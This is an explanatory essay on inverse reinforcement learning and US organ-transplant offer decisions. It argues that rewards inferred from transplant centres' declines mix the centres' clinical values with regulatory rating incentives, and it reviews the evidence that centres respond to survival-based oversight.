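# Learning values from expert decisions when institutions reward something else: the case of declined organ offers

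## How organ offers are decided and how a reward is inferred from decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a decision-maker wants from their choices. An analyst assumes some link between wants and choices, then computes the wants that best explain a record of decisions.

Organ transplantation in the United States supplies a very large record of this kind. When a deceased donor's kidney, heart or liver becomes available, hospitals accept or decline it for one waiting patient after another, and a national computer system stores their decisions. About 100,000 people are waiting at any time, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). Yet Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* that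 nearly 30% of the kidneys surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted, though many were probably usable when they left the donor. Regulators grade hospitals on their results, so hospitals' decisions about organs may reflect the grading as well as the good of the patient.

### One offer, from donor to answer

An organ offer is a proposal to a transplant centre that a particular donor organ go to a particular patient. The centre is the hospital programme that puts the patient on the waiting list, accepts or declines the offer, and performs the transplant if it accepts.

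Only about 1% of people who die in the United States could become organ donors, according to *Is it really a list?*, an explainer from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor responsible for the matching software. An organ procurement organisation (OPO) is the regional non-profit that seeks consent for donation, recovers organs and offers them to transplant centres. After the patient's own doctor declares death, OPO staff gather medical information and enter the donor's blood type, tissue type, body size and organ condition into the matching software.

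The software searches everyone who is waiting and ranks those who fit, using blood type, immune characteristics, organ size, medical urgency and time spent waiting. It creates a new ranking, or "match run", for every organ, so there is no single national queue. One donor's list may include thousands of candidates, according to *Organ allocation* (2025), a leaflet from LifeSource, one of the OPOs. A patient who fits biologically can still be missing from the list, because surgeons may set requirements in advance, such as a donor younger than 40 (Neergaard, *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant*, 2026). When an organ is ruled out this way, the record shows no declined offer.

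The OPO sends offers electronically, starting at the top of the list. PBS's *This website makes organ transplants in the U.S. possible* describes surgeons waking up, stopping their cars or stepping out of meetings to log on and read the donor's laboratory results and life history. Each centre has an hour to decline or enter a "provisional yes", according to *Modify Organ Offer Acceptance Limits* from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national network that writes the allocation rules. Only the centre whose patient currently stands first must give a final answer. If that centre declines, the next centre with a provisional yes has 30 minutes to give its own final answer, under a rule that OPTN (2017) announced.

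In these records, a final answer is better evidence of a considered decision than a provisional yes. Programmes receive so many offers that staff may enter a provisional yes without evaluating the organ, a problem that OPTN's *Redefining Provisional Yes and the Approach to Organ Offer and Acceptance* acknowledges.

A declined organ is offered to the next patient on the list, who is often at another hospital, where surgeons may judge it differently. Some surgeons have more experience with kidneys that have extra arteries or that come from older and sicker donors. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told Neergaard that how quickly a patient gets a kidney varies roughly 16-fold between centres, and gave this difference in experience as one reason.

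Each decline takes time, during which the organ deteriorates. Matching starts before the recovery surgery, which helps, but a hard-to-place kidney can still be refused many times. Husain, King and colleagues (2019) found in *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* that the median transplanted kidney is offered to seven candidates before somebody accepts it, and a quarter are first offered to at least 73. An organ that nobody accepts in time goes unused, so an OPO that fears losing one may abandon the ranking and offer it directly to a centre likely to say yes. Staff call this out-of-sequence allocation. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* that its share for kidneys rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. They also report that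 the share of such exceptions fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026, after the federal government began to scrutinise the practice.

### Who controls what

The centre decides whether to accept an organ offer, which patients join its list, and what advance requirements to attach to them.

The OPO controls organ recovery and runs the offers. UNOS's *The national organ donation and transplant system* describes 55 of these organisations, each with its own territory. They have no say over whether a surgeon accepts, which is contentious because the government grades them partly on how many of their organs end up in patients. A poor grade can lead to closure. Mukherjee (2026), in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*, reported that the federal health department moved in August 2026 to decertify an OPO called Network for Hope over patient safety failures.

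The OPTN controls the order of the list. Its volunteer committees of doctors, other transplant professionals, patients, donor families and members of the public write the policy, and UNOS turns it into software. UNOS has held the federal contract to run the network since 1986, though a 2023 law lets the government divide the work among several contractors, according to The Incidental Economist's *The United States’ Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network*. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration oversees the contractors.

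According to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, another contractor runs the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which holds data on every donor, listed patient and recipient in the country. The registry does not allocate organs, but it influences centres by publishing statistics on each one, including outcome measures such as the share of transplanted organs still working after one year. A centre with a poor rating can lose insurance contracts or even its certification.

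Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, is running a mandatory trial for selected kidney transplant hospitals. It pays those that score well up to $15,000 per transplant and charges those that score badly up to $2,000 per transplant, according to *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare.

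Patients have little control over these decisions. A centre can decline a kidney without telling the patient about the offer or the reason for declining it. Husain and colleagues followed 280,041 kidney candidates who received at least one offer between 2008 and 2015, counting only offers of kidneys that surgeons later transplanted into someone lower on the list. Candidates who died waiting had received a median of 16 such offers, nearly the same as the median of 17 for those who got a deceased donor's kidney. A more recent study cited by Neergaard found a median of 25 declined offers among kidney patients who died on the list.

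Katherine Screws, the patient in Neergaard's story, lost her small intestine in a car crash in 2022. In late 2024 she wrote to OPOs around the country to ask whether they were searching properly for a donor. Her local OPO found in its records that it had made nine offers for her during 2024 and that her transplant team had rejected them all, partly because of technical preferences about how surgeons retrieve the organ. She joined a second hospital's list and had a transplant within weeks.

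In a survey of 755 patients cited in CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026), 64% wanted reports on their offers and 87% thought hospitals should have to inform candidates about them. CMS had proposed that every six months, hospitals in its kidney trial tell patients with at least three years of waiting time how many offers the hospital had declined for them and why. It dropped this from its June 2026 rule after commenters objected to the burden, so there is still no general requirement to discuss offers with patients. A yes or no in the record is therefore the hospital's decision and may not reflect what the patient would have chosen.

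### From decisions to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for more desirable ones. A program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Chess suits this approach because the reward is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. For many other tasks, such as clearing a table or choosing among donor kidneys, the reward is hard to write down, even though skilled people do them well.

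Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an unknown reward from observed decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to work by Ng and Russell in 2000 and show that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Economists typically study how workers choose between job offers, while engineers typically study how expert pilots fly a helicopter. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that both groups work from a fixed log of situations and actions and never observe the reward.

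Something has to connect the reward to the log. The simplest assumption would be that experts always take the action with the higher reward, but then a centre would give the same answer to every offer with the same description, and real centres do not. One explanation is that the analyst sees less than the surgeon. A remark from the recovering surgeon or a patient with a fever that morning can tip the decision without appearing in the data. The usual remedy is to add a random term to the value of each action, standing for whatever the analyst cannot see. With a particular bell-like distribution for that term (the Gumbel, or extreme value, distribution), the probability of each action becomes proportional to the exponential of its reward. This is the softmax rule. For a choice between accepting and declining it reduces to

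P(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−R))

where R is the reward of accepting minus the reward of declining.

Suppose R = −1, so that declining is somewhat better. Then exp(1) is about 2.72, and the probability of acceptance is 1/(1 + 2.72), or 27%. At R = 0 the two actions are equally good and the probability is 50%. At R = 1 it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. The curve flattens towards the ends, so a centre that accepts only 2% of some class of offers has an R of about −3.9 for them. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022), which studies liver offers, multiplies the reward by a factor that sets how consistent the decision-maker is. As that factor grows, the decision-maker comes closer to always taking the better action.

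Solving the same formula for R gives R = ln(P/(1 − P)), which lets an analyst infer rewards from decisions. If a centre accepts 73 of 100 kidneys from younger donors and 27 of 100 from older donors who are otherwise alike, its R is about 1 for the younger donors and about −1 for the older ones, so being older carries a weight of about −2. Real offers differ in dozens of ways at once, so the analyst usually writes R as a weighted sum of features, such as donor age, kidney function and distance, and uses maximum likelihood to find the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable. The procedure does not assume that the centre's reasons are medical, so the weight of −2 reflects whatever made it less willing to take kidneys from older donors.

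There is a complication, because a decline does not end the matter. The patient stays on the list and may get a better offer next month, or may die. The full version of IRL therefore scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what is likely to follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, and r is the immediate reward. The sum weights the value V of each possible next situation s′ by its probability p, and β is a number below 1 that discounts future value. The R in the acceptance formula is Q for accepting minus Q for declining.

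Two surgeons with the same wishes can accept kidneys at very different rates if they expect different future offers. As a made-up example, suppose a transplant with today's kidney is worth 5, waiting brings either a better kidney worth 8 or nothing, and β = 0.9. A surgeon who puts the chance of the better kidney at five in six values waiting at 6, so R = −1 and the surgeon accepts 27% of the time. A surgeon who puts the chance at five in nine values waiting at 4, so R = 1 and the acceptance rate is 73%. Husain and colleagues suggest that the decision to decline may depend partly on how soon a centre expects something better, so real centres plausibly differ in this way.

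Analysts sometimes ignore the future consequences of a decision. Hüyük and colleagues treat each liver offer as a separate decision, reasoning that which organs arrive next hardly depends on what anyone did with the last one. This is reasonable for the supply of organs, but less obviously right for the patient, who is still waiting after an offer is declined.

### Three uses of an inferred reward

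One reason to infer a reward is to predict decisions. Planners who want to simulate a new allocation policy need to know which offers centres would accept. The heart simulator in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) learns this from 756,299 past examples. *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* starts with nearly 218 million kidney offers and keeps about 14 million after removing bypassed offers and applying other exclusions. Its predictions are intended to help reorder or skip candidates whose centres would refuse anyway.

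Both of these models learn directly which features go with acceptance, without using a reward. That may be all a forecaster needs while conditions stay the same. Rewards become useful for prediction when the rules change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past data offered almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated what car owners wanted and used those preferences to compute how they would behave under other taxes. The equivalent for transplantation would be to forecast how centres would respond to offers if the government graded the centres differently.

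An analyst can also use a reward to describe priorities, reading its weights to learn how much a centre's answers depend on donor age or the patient's urgency. Hüyük and colleagues have this use in mind for livers. A policy-maker who issues a guideline raising the importance of some factor could check whether that factor gained weight in later decisions. They distinguish what a decision-maker "appears to be" optimising from what the decision-maker "ought to be" optimising, and set out to infer both from the record. For understanding behaviour, they emphasise the first and how it changes over the years. Either estimate calls for caution because, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes, several different rewards can often fit the same choices.

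The most ambitious use of an inferred reward is to direct a system that acts in the expert's place. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) distinguishes imitation learning, which copies the expert's actions, from apprenticeship learning, which aims to do as well as the expert by the expert's own standard. A system with the right reward can handle situations the expert never met. The largest published example that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes, improving route quality by 16 to 24%.

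Nothing on that scale directs organ offers, but automation has been proposed. Pollack and colleagues built a program to recommend which kidneys should leave the normal sequence. It uses past match runs to estimate the chance that some centre will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated bypassing the queue needlessly as half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in it, so the program should recommend a bypass whenever that chance is below two-thirds. In a test on 21,574 kidneys, explicit rules settled 93.5% of cases and left the rest for further review.

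Pollack and colleagues chose the costs themselves, so their method is not inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). But the acceptance probabilities come directly from centres' past decisions, which, they warn, record "what was done rather than what should have been done". In the data, a kidney that centres refused for bad reasons looks much like one they refused for good reasons. Pollack and colleagues therefore had an AI agent compare the program's rules with the medical literature and flag those worth reviewing.

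One centre may turn down an older donor's kidney because a failure within the year would hurt its rating, while another turns down the same kidney because its patient would do better to wait. The formula assigns both decisions the same negative R. This may not matter for forecasting, provided the ratings stay as they are. But someone who reads the weight on donor age as a medical judgement would be wrong about the first centre, and a machine trained to pursue that reward would keep making decisions that protect the centre's rating. How much this happens is an empirical question. If the way regulators judge centres has shaped the decisions, which of the three uses is still valid?

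## Stated policy, intended values, incentives and beliefs

At least four things can lead a centre to decline an organ. Stated policy consists of the aims and rules for organ allocation that the responsible bodies have written down. Intended values are what the people the centre acts for want the decision to achieve, or what the expert would want on reflection. An institutional incentive is a reward or penalty that an organisation or regulator attaches to a decision, apart from its effect on the patient. A belief is the decision-maker's estimate of how likely each outcome is, which may be wrong.

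Imagine four centres that each accept 27% of kidneys from donors in their late sixties. By the softmax rule, R (the reward of accepting minus the reward of declining) is −1 at all of them. In made-up units, R might break down as

R = believed benefit to the patient − expected penalty to the centre − cost of departing from a written rule

| Centre | Believed benefit | Penalty | Rule | R | What would raise acceptance to 73% |
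|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Staff coming to value the outcomes differently |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Removing the penalty |
| C | −1, but 1 with an accurate forecast | 0 | 0 | −1 | An accurate forecast |
| D | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Rewriting the rule |

The last column suggests that the four can be told apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the surgeons' answers change. Surgeons at Centre C start accepting offers once they see good survival figures, whereas those at Centre A have seen the figures and still think that a patient doing well on dialysis should not risk the operation.

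Policy and incentives are easy to confuse because both come from outside the centre and the same agency may set both. A rule ranks patients or forbids something, whereas an incentive, such as grading a centre on one-year survival, discourages a choice that the rules permit. Policy also differs from the values behind it, since a written rule can be out of date, badly drafted, or a compromise that nobody likes much.

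Whatever is left at Centre A could include motives the surgeon would not defend on reflection, such as a dislike of operating at three in the morning.

### What the written policy asks for

U.S. Congress' *National Organ Transplant Act* (1984) set out the founding aims. It required each OPO to make systematic efforts "to acquire all useable organs from potential donors" and to allocate them by established medical criteria. The national network had to match organs to listed patients, especially those whose immune systems make a match hard to find. The Act mostly left fairness to a 25-member task force, which had a year to recommend ways of assuring equitable access.

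According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added the words "equitably among transplant patients" to the network's duties only in 1990. The same amendments added two other duties. In the current text on the website CustomsMobile, the network must work to increase the supply of donated organs and report every year on costs and patient outcomes at each transplant centre.

The federal transplant regulation, 42 CFR Part 121, sets requirements for allocation policies in its section *Allocation of organs* (available in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). The policies must rest on sound medical judgment and seek the best use of donated organs. They must aim to avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, promote patients' access and make placement efficient. They must rank patients from most to least medically urgent and share organs over as wide an area as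 feasible. They must also preserve a programme's ability to decline an offer. When the federal health department issued the rule, it said it did not intend any provision to interfere with the discretion of health professionals and patients (HHS, 1999).

The stated policy is far from a reward function because it doesn't specify how to weigh its aims against each other. For a doubtful kidney, the aim of avoiding waste favours accepting and the aim of avoiding futile transplants favours declining, but the text doesn't specify how many wasted kidneys are as bad as one futile transplant. Because the regulation protects the right to decline, a single refusal neither carries out the policy nor breaches it. The policy still affects the record of decisions, since it determines which patients receive which offers.

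The regulation also differs from the measures that centres worry about. It requires the network to supply data on total life-years before and after transplantation, statistically adjusted for difficult cases. Anagnostides and colleagues describe public ratings based instead on survival on the waiting list, time to transplant, and one-year survival of the transplanted organ. Officials use short horizons because a twenty-year survival figure arrives too late to help anyone supervise a hospital.

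### Why incentives and aims separate

Economists study this kind of problem with a model of a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when the job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school gains B(t₁, t₂) but observes only a noisy score for basic skills. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per point. The best bonus is

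α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The subscripts mark derivatives. B₁ is what the school gains from a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is the same gain for thinking skills. C₁₂ is positive when work on one makes work on the other more tiring. The denominator reduces the bonus when the score is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r).

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of thinking-skills effort that the teacher drops for each extra unit spent on basic skills, so the numerator is the gain from the measured task minus the loss from the task it displaces. Suppose basic skills are worth 1 per unit and thinking skills 2. If the teacher drops half a unit of thinking-skills effort for each extra unit spent on basic skills, the numerator is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the school should pay no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the teacher drops only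 a quarter of a unit, the numerator is 0.5, and with a perfect test the best bonus is half what it would be if basic skills were the whole job.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose work is worthless without some quality that the customer cannot measure. They prove that if an hour is equally tiring whichever part of the job it goes to, the best contract is a flat fee, because any bonus for finishing on time would draw all the contractor's attention to that goal. The proof assumes, as economists often do not, that people will do a certain amount of good work without extra pay. That assumption seems safe for surgeons, since most of them care about their patients' survival without being paid a bonus for it.

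Answering organ offers involves choosing cases more than spreading effort, but the model covers this too. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a plan to act differently in different situations is mathematically a list of efforts, one per situation. In transplantation, the survival of people who receive organs is fairly easy to measure. The harm from a refusal is harder to measure, because a patient who dies a year after a declined offer might have died anyway. The ratings do include waiting-list survival and time to transplant, so the problem is the balance between measures. In later lecture slides, Holmstrom (2018) gave two ways to correct an imbalance: pay more for the neglected task, or pay less for the one that competes with it.

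The school in this model knows what it wants but cannot observe all of it. Often the principal cannot write down what it wants. A reward function, for example, is an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify the right action and its reward in every possible state of the world. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), nobody can write one for an AI system, because there are too many situations to list and human values are hard to turn into a formula.

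Contracts between people are also incomplete, but they mostly work because law and custom fill the gaps. A surgeon whose hospital asks for high one-year survival understands, without being told, that the hospital doesn't want every seriously ill patient turned away. A machine given only the survival figure doesn't have that context. IRL might recover the surgeon's understanding from past decisions, but those decisions also reflect the surgeon's response to the survival figure, and the log doesn't separate the two influences.

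### Four hard cases

A surgeon trains at a centre that avoids kidneys from older donors because regulators have penalised it, and comes away sincerely convinced that such kidneys do badly. Years later, at a hospital in no danger of a penalty, the surgeon still declines them. Although an incentive led to this conviction, the surgeon is now acting on a belief, so removing every penalty would not change the decisions, while good survival data might. The belief is also hard to correct because the surgeon doesn't transplant these kidneys and so has no chance to see one succeed.

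If the data don't change this surgeon's mind, the training may have altered the surgeon's values, for instance by making a death after surgery feel worse than a death on the waiting list. Whether the altered value counts as intended depends on whether the surgeon would still endorse it after learning that it came from training.

A centre might decline an organ for one patient so that it can stay open for many. ProPublica's *Feds to Investigate Hospital Alleged to Have Kept Vegetative Patient Alive* describes a parallel case at a heart programme in Newark, New Jersey. According to current and former employees, staff did not offer hospice care to one recipient's family because they wanted the man to live at least a year after his surgery. On a recording, the programme's director doubted that this was ethical but called it "for the global good of the future transplant recipients". Bioethics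 Today's *When Patients Are Maintained to Improve Hospital Stats* also quotes the director as saying "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". According to a later statement in Insider NJ, federal and state reviews closed without corroborating the allegations against the director.

That case concerned care after a transplant, but the same reasoning could lead a centre to refuse a risky organ, and WNYC's *It's Very Unethical* reports that some centres have done so. Such a refusal is a response to an incentive rather than an expression of intended values, even when the motive is the good of patients, because without the penalty the centre would lose its reason for refusing.

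The habit also depends on a belief that one more death could close the programme. That belief has some basis. Parker and Chin (2020), in *Epistemic Authority and Trust in Shared Decision Making About Organ Transplantation*, count more than 20 programmes that lost Medicare funding, most of which shut down, and another 40 that went on probation within a decade. They also note that a heart or lung transplant is billed at over $1 million, so concern for future patients and concern for revenue lead to the same decision. A machine that learned this habit and then worked somewhere with no threat of closure would sacrifice its current patient without any benefit to future ones.

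Sometimes a clinician bends or breaks a rule because the rule is wrong. Parker and Chin describe French centres that abandoned a requirement of six months without alcohol and gave livers to active drinkers with severe alcoholic hepatitis. Six months later, survival among the recipients was more than 50 percentage points higher than it would have been without a transplant. The average American liver recipient has no significant survival advantage by that point. These clinicians departed from a written rule to make better use of organs, which was presumably the rule's purpose. An analyst who defined good practice by the rule would have marked their decisions as mistakes. But the evidence that they were right came from the survival figures, since a sincere clinician with a worse hunch would have left a similar record of rule-breaking.

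The reverse case is a centre that follows a rule its staff reject. In 1988 Congress told the network to adopt standards for preventing the acquisition of organs infected with HIV, and it removed the requirement in 2013, according to the U.S. Code. Some staff may have thought this wrong for patients who already had HIV and needed a kidney. As long as they complied, their records matched those of colleagues who agreed with the ban. A model fitted to either record would assign a very large negative weight to HIV infection, or could not estimate a weight because the choice never arose. Current law allows such organs to go to recipients who already have HIV, subject to conditions, so staff who opposed the ban and staff who supported it can now make different decisions.

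### The argument, premise by premise

The case against reading an inferred reward as a statement of experts' values goes as follows.

1. IRL credits to the reward anything that shifts decisions in a regular way, unless the analyst's model accounts for it elsewhere.
2. Experts' decisions respond to institutional incentives.
3. In some cases the incentive and the intended values favour different decisions.
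4. The analyst's model has no separate term for the incentive, or the data contain no variation that would reveal its size.
5. Therefore the inferred reward includes the incentive, and its weights do not state the experts' values.

Premise 1 nearly describes the method itself, which has no access to the reasons behind a decision. A similar argument applies to mistaken beliefs, because a model that assumes experts forecast accurately will also include their forecasting errors in the reward it infers.

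Premise 2 is a factual claim, and the argument holds even if the response is small. The multitask and incomplete-contract arguments support premise 3 by showing that a sensible measure can diverge from the aim behind it, though they do not show how often this happens. Premise 3 is probably false for most offers. When an organ is plainly unusable, the surgeon, the patient and the regulator all want the centre to decline. The conflict arises over doubtful organs, which are also the ones on which people would want a machine's advice.

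Premise 4 is the one an analyst can do the most to avoid. The penalty is an omitted payoff, which is something the decision-maker cares about that is missing from the data or the model. If regulators change how they grade centres and the analyst has decisions from before and after the change, the analyst may be able to estimate the penalty's effect and remove it.

The inferred reward may still contain a good deal of clinical value, and the experts need not have acted in bad faith. But it is unsuitable for directing a machine. It can still be used to forecast decisions as long as the grading stays the same. It can also be used to describe the experts' priorities, provided the reader takes the weights as priorities in practice, with the penalties included.

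### Is the penalty part of what the public wants?

A defender of outcome measures could reject the contrast between incentives and values. Congress ordered annual reports on each centre's patient outcomes in the same amendments that made equity a duty of the network. The federal regulation requires policy-makers to avoid futile transplants. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, made survival a condition of approval in *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007). It first published a proposal and then adopted all the recommendations of the department's inspector general. CMS said the purpose was to set clear expectations for safe, high-quality care.

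Donated organs are a public gift, and the public normally decides how to use them through stated policy. A surgeon's private judgement has a much weaker claim to represent the public. Some surgeons, left alone, would transplant scarce organs into patients who could not benefit. If an analyst removes the effect of the penalty from these surgeons' decisions, the inferred values will reflect their enthusiasm for transplanting, and it is not obvious why anyone should prefer those values.

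This argument has considerable merit. It rules out treating a surgeon's behaviour without penalties as the gold standard, and where a penalty restrains a reckless surgeon, the penalised decision is closer to what the public intends. But it supports the aim behind the measure, not every reaction the measure provokes. In the same 2007 rule, CMS describes investigating and citing a hospital whose liver centre was accused of turning down many organs. Evidently the regulators did not think mass refusal carried out their wishes.

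*Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (National Academies, 2022) called the transplant system "perfectly designed to achieve the results it gets". By this the committee meant that the system's features produce its results, several of which it criticized, including the waste of recovered kidneys. It also concluded that no single metric could adequately assess the system. The public can endorse a survival measure without endorsing everything hospitals do to satisfy it.

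### Whose values?

Another objection is that no single party holds the "intended values". A patient wants the best chance for themselves. Anagnostides and colleagues describe centres as wanting to perform as many transplants as possible while keeping their metrics good enough for the regulator. The regulator is supposed to care about everyone on the waiting list. Interests also differ within these groups. For example, small rural centres gain from sharing organs over wider areas, while urban centres lose.

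A vote would not obviously settle what "we" intend. Anagnostides and colleagues cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that under any reasonable voting rule, somebody will in some situation have a reason to misreport their preferences. If there is no fact about what "we" intend, it makes no sense to complain that an inferred reward departs from it.

An analyst who uses the phrase should say whose values it refers to, but the argument holds for each of the obvious candidates. Patients have some interest in their centre staying open, but little reason to want an organ offered to them declined to protect its rating. The regulator cited a centre over its refusals. Even the director in Newark, who defended putting the programme first, doubted that it was right. These parties would disagree about what the reward should be, but it is hard to find one who would choose the reward inferred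 from the record.

The objection still applies to anyone building a machine, because the designer has to choose which values it should follow. The written policy partly answers this. It publicly sets the order of the list, by urgency and the other stated aims, and HHS left medical decisions within that order to "individual health professionals and patients". On that reading, the patient's values should govern the answer to an offer, with the doctor's advice and within limits set by the public. Current practice falls short of this. The National Academies committee found significant shortfalls in how well decisions centre on the potential recipient, and patients commonly never learn that an offer came.

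### Gaming or clinical judgement?

Clinicians complain that outsiders mistake ordinary medical care for gaming. In 2018 the network divided heart patients into six tiers of urgency and gave high priority to those on a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart. The share of patients on a pump before transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, which Anagnostides and colleagues treat as likely manipulation.

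They also give the opposing argument that moving a patient up a tier may correct the policy's mistake, because the tiers are crude and an experienced clinician notices signs of danger that no form records. Their data lend this some support. Among patients in the most urgent category who died waiting, the middle half died between 13 and 118 days after listing, so the category groups together people in very different danger. The same argument applies to refusals. If the ranking offers an organ to the wrong patient, declining it sends it on to someone who may be a better match. An analyst who filters out such decisions as distortions would discard the expertise that made the record worth learning from.

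Pump use rose after the rules changed, but the timing does not settle this, because a clinician who was correcting the new rules would also have started then. Data on which patients got the pumps would be more informative. A clinician correcting the tiers would choose patients whose danger the tiers understate, and would weigh the gain in priority against the device's risks, which include bleeding.

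Clinical and rating-driven motives are easier to tell apart in refusals. A surgeon who declines an organ because it is wrong for the patient has no reason to be stricter when the centre is close to a penalty or a reporting period is about to end. If refusals vary with those things, and the patients and organs are otherwise alike, clinical judgement is a poor explanation for the variation. Some refusals will be both clinically sound and good for the centre's rating. No test on a single decision of this kind can separate the motives, and the difference matters only once the rating rules change.

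## Evidence that transplant centres respond to how they are measured

If ratings influence refusals, centres should decline more organs as they get closer to a penalty. Researchers have been able to test this since 2007, when Medicare first made survival after a transplant a condition of its approval for kidney programmes. Before then, the national network reviewed programmes with poor results but preferred advice to punishment. It had only twice recommended that the government withdraw a programme's certification, according to Ng (2024), in *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers*.

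### The 2007 rule

CMS adopted the test that the network was already using. Every six months the registry counts how many of a centre's patients died, and how many transplanted organs failed, within a year of surgery. It compares each count with an expected number, which it gets by risk adjustment, a statistical correction meant to keep difficult cases from counting against a centre. A model fitted to transplants across the country gives each operation a predicted chance of failure, using facts such as the donor's age and whether the recipient has diabetes. The expected number is the sum of those chances. A centre's results were unacceptable if, for either deaths or organ failures, all of these held:

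- observed minus expected was greater than 3;
- observed divided by expected (the observed-to-expected ratio) was greater than 1.5;
- the one-sided p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a centre of ordinary quality would do this badly by chance less than 5% of the time.

The network had used these thresholds to choose centres for a closer look, whereas CMS used them to decide whether a centre kept its approval. *Patient selection in the presence of regulatory oversight based on healthcare report* (Ouayogodé and Schnier, 2021) explains that CMS began a formal review only after a centre had crossed all three thresholds at least twice within three years. It adds that no kidney programme was decertified and closed between 2003 and 2010, so kidney centres in this period were reacting mostly to the threat of decertification. The closures that Parker and Chin counted must have involved other organs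 or later years.

The threat was serious because Medicare was the primary or secondary payer for 69% of kidney transplants. Other insurers required centres to meet the same or stricter standards, according to *The Effect of Performance Standards on Health Care Provider Behavior* (Stith and Hirth, 2016).

The rule had no equal penalty for a patient who died waiting. CMS knew such deaths could signal trouble, and the rule's text describes a liver centre that performed 7 transplants in 2005 while 20 of its patients died on the list. CMS responded by requiring most programmes to average at least 10 transplants a year. A centre that met this minimum could decline a doubtful kidney, and if the patient later died on dialysis, the death would not count towards the survival test.

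### How much one more failure matters

The table shows the results of the three-part test for programmes of different sizes if the registry expects 8% of kidneys to fail within a year, which is close to the national rate in 2006. Each report covers two and a half years of transplants. The calculation uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events.

| Transplants in 2.5 years | Expected failures | Failures needed for a flag | Chance that luck alone flags an ordinary programme | Rise in the ratio from one more failure |
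|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 14 | 3.4% | 0.125 |
| 500 | 40 | 61 | 0.1% | 0.025 |

The smallest programme is flagged once it has six failures. Bad luck is much more likely to cause this than to get the largest programme flagged. The medium programme is at the greatest risk, because the requirement of more than three excess failures partly protects very small programmes. Each transplant is counted in five consecutive reports, so a failure stays on a centre's record for years.

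Suppose the smallest programme already has five failures and is offered a kidney with a 10% chance of failing. Accepting it adds 0.1 to the expected count and, on average, 0.1 to the observed count, so the risk adjustment is accurate. But the programme gains almost nothing if the kidney works, and if it fails, the programme has six failures against 2.1 expected and crosses all three thresholds. A kidney with a 4% chance of failing would be safer for the programme, and declining both would be safest. A programme close to the thresholds can therefore have a reason to avoid risky organs even when the adjustment is accurate.

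### Fewer transplants at flagged centres

The earliest studies counted transplants. Schold, Buccini and colleagues (2013), in *The Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume in the United States*, followed 203 adult kidney centres through six reports between January 2007 and July 2009. Forty-six of them had significantly worse survival than expected in at least one report. The number of transplants fell by an average of 22.4 at those centres and rose by an average of 7.8 at the others.

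White, Zinsser and colleagues (2015) found a similar divide over a longer period. Between 2006 and 2011, kidney transplants fell by 38% (766 operations) at programmes that kept failing the Medicare standard and rose by 6% (638 operations) at programmes that kept meeting it. The failing programmes cut their use of "expanded criteria" kidneys by 55%. These kidneys come from donors aged 60 or over, or from donors in their fifties with at least two of three risk factors: high blood pressure, death from a stroke and poor kidney function.

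These numbers may reflect more than refusals, because a programme can also shrink when patients stop coming. Schold and colleagues found that the low-rated centres lost privately insured patients in particular, as one would expect if insurers were sending their customers elsewhere. Transplants from living donors also fell. Surgeons can't have caused that part of the decline by turning down organ offers, because living donors' kidneys don't come through the offer system.

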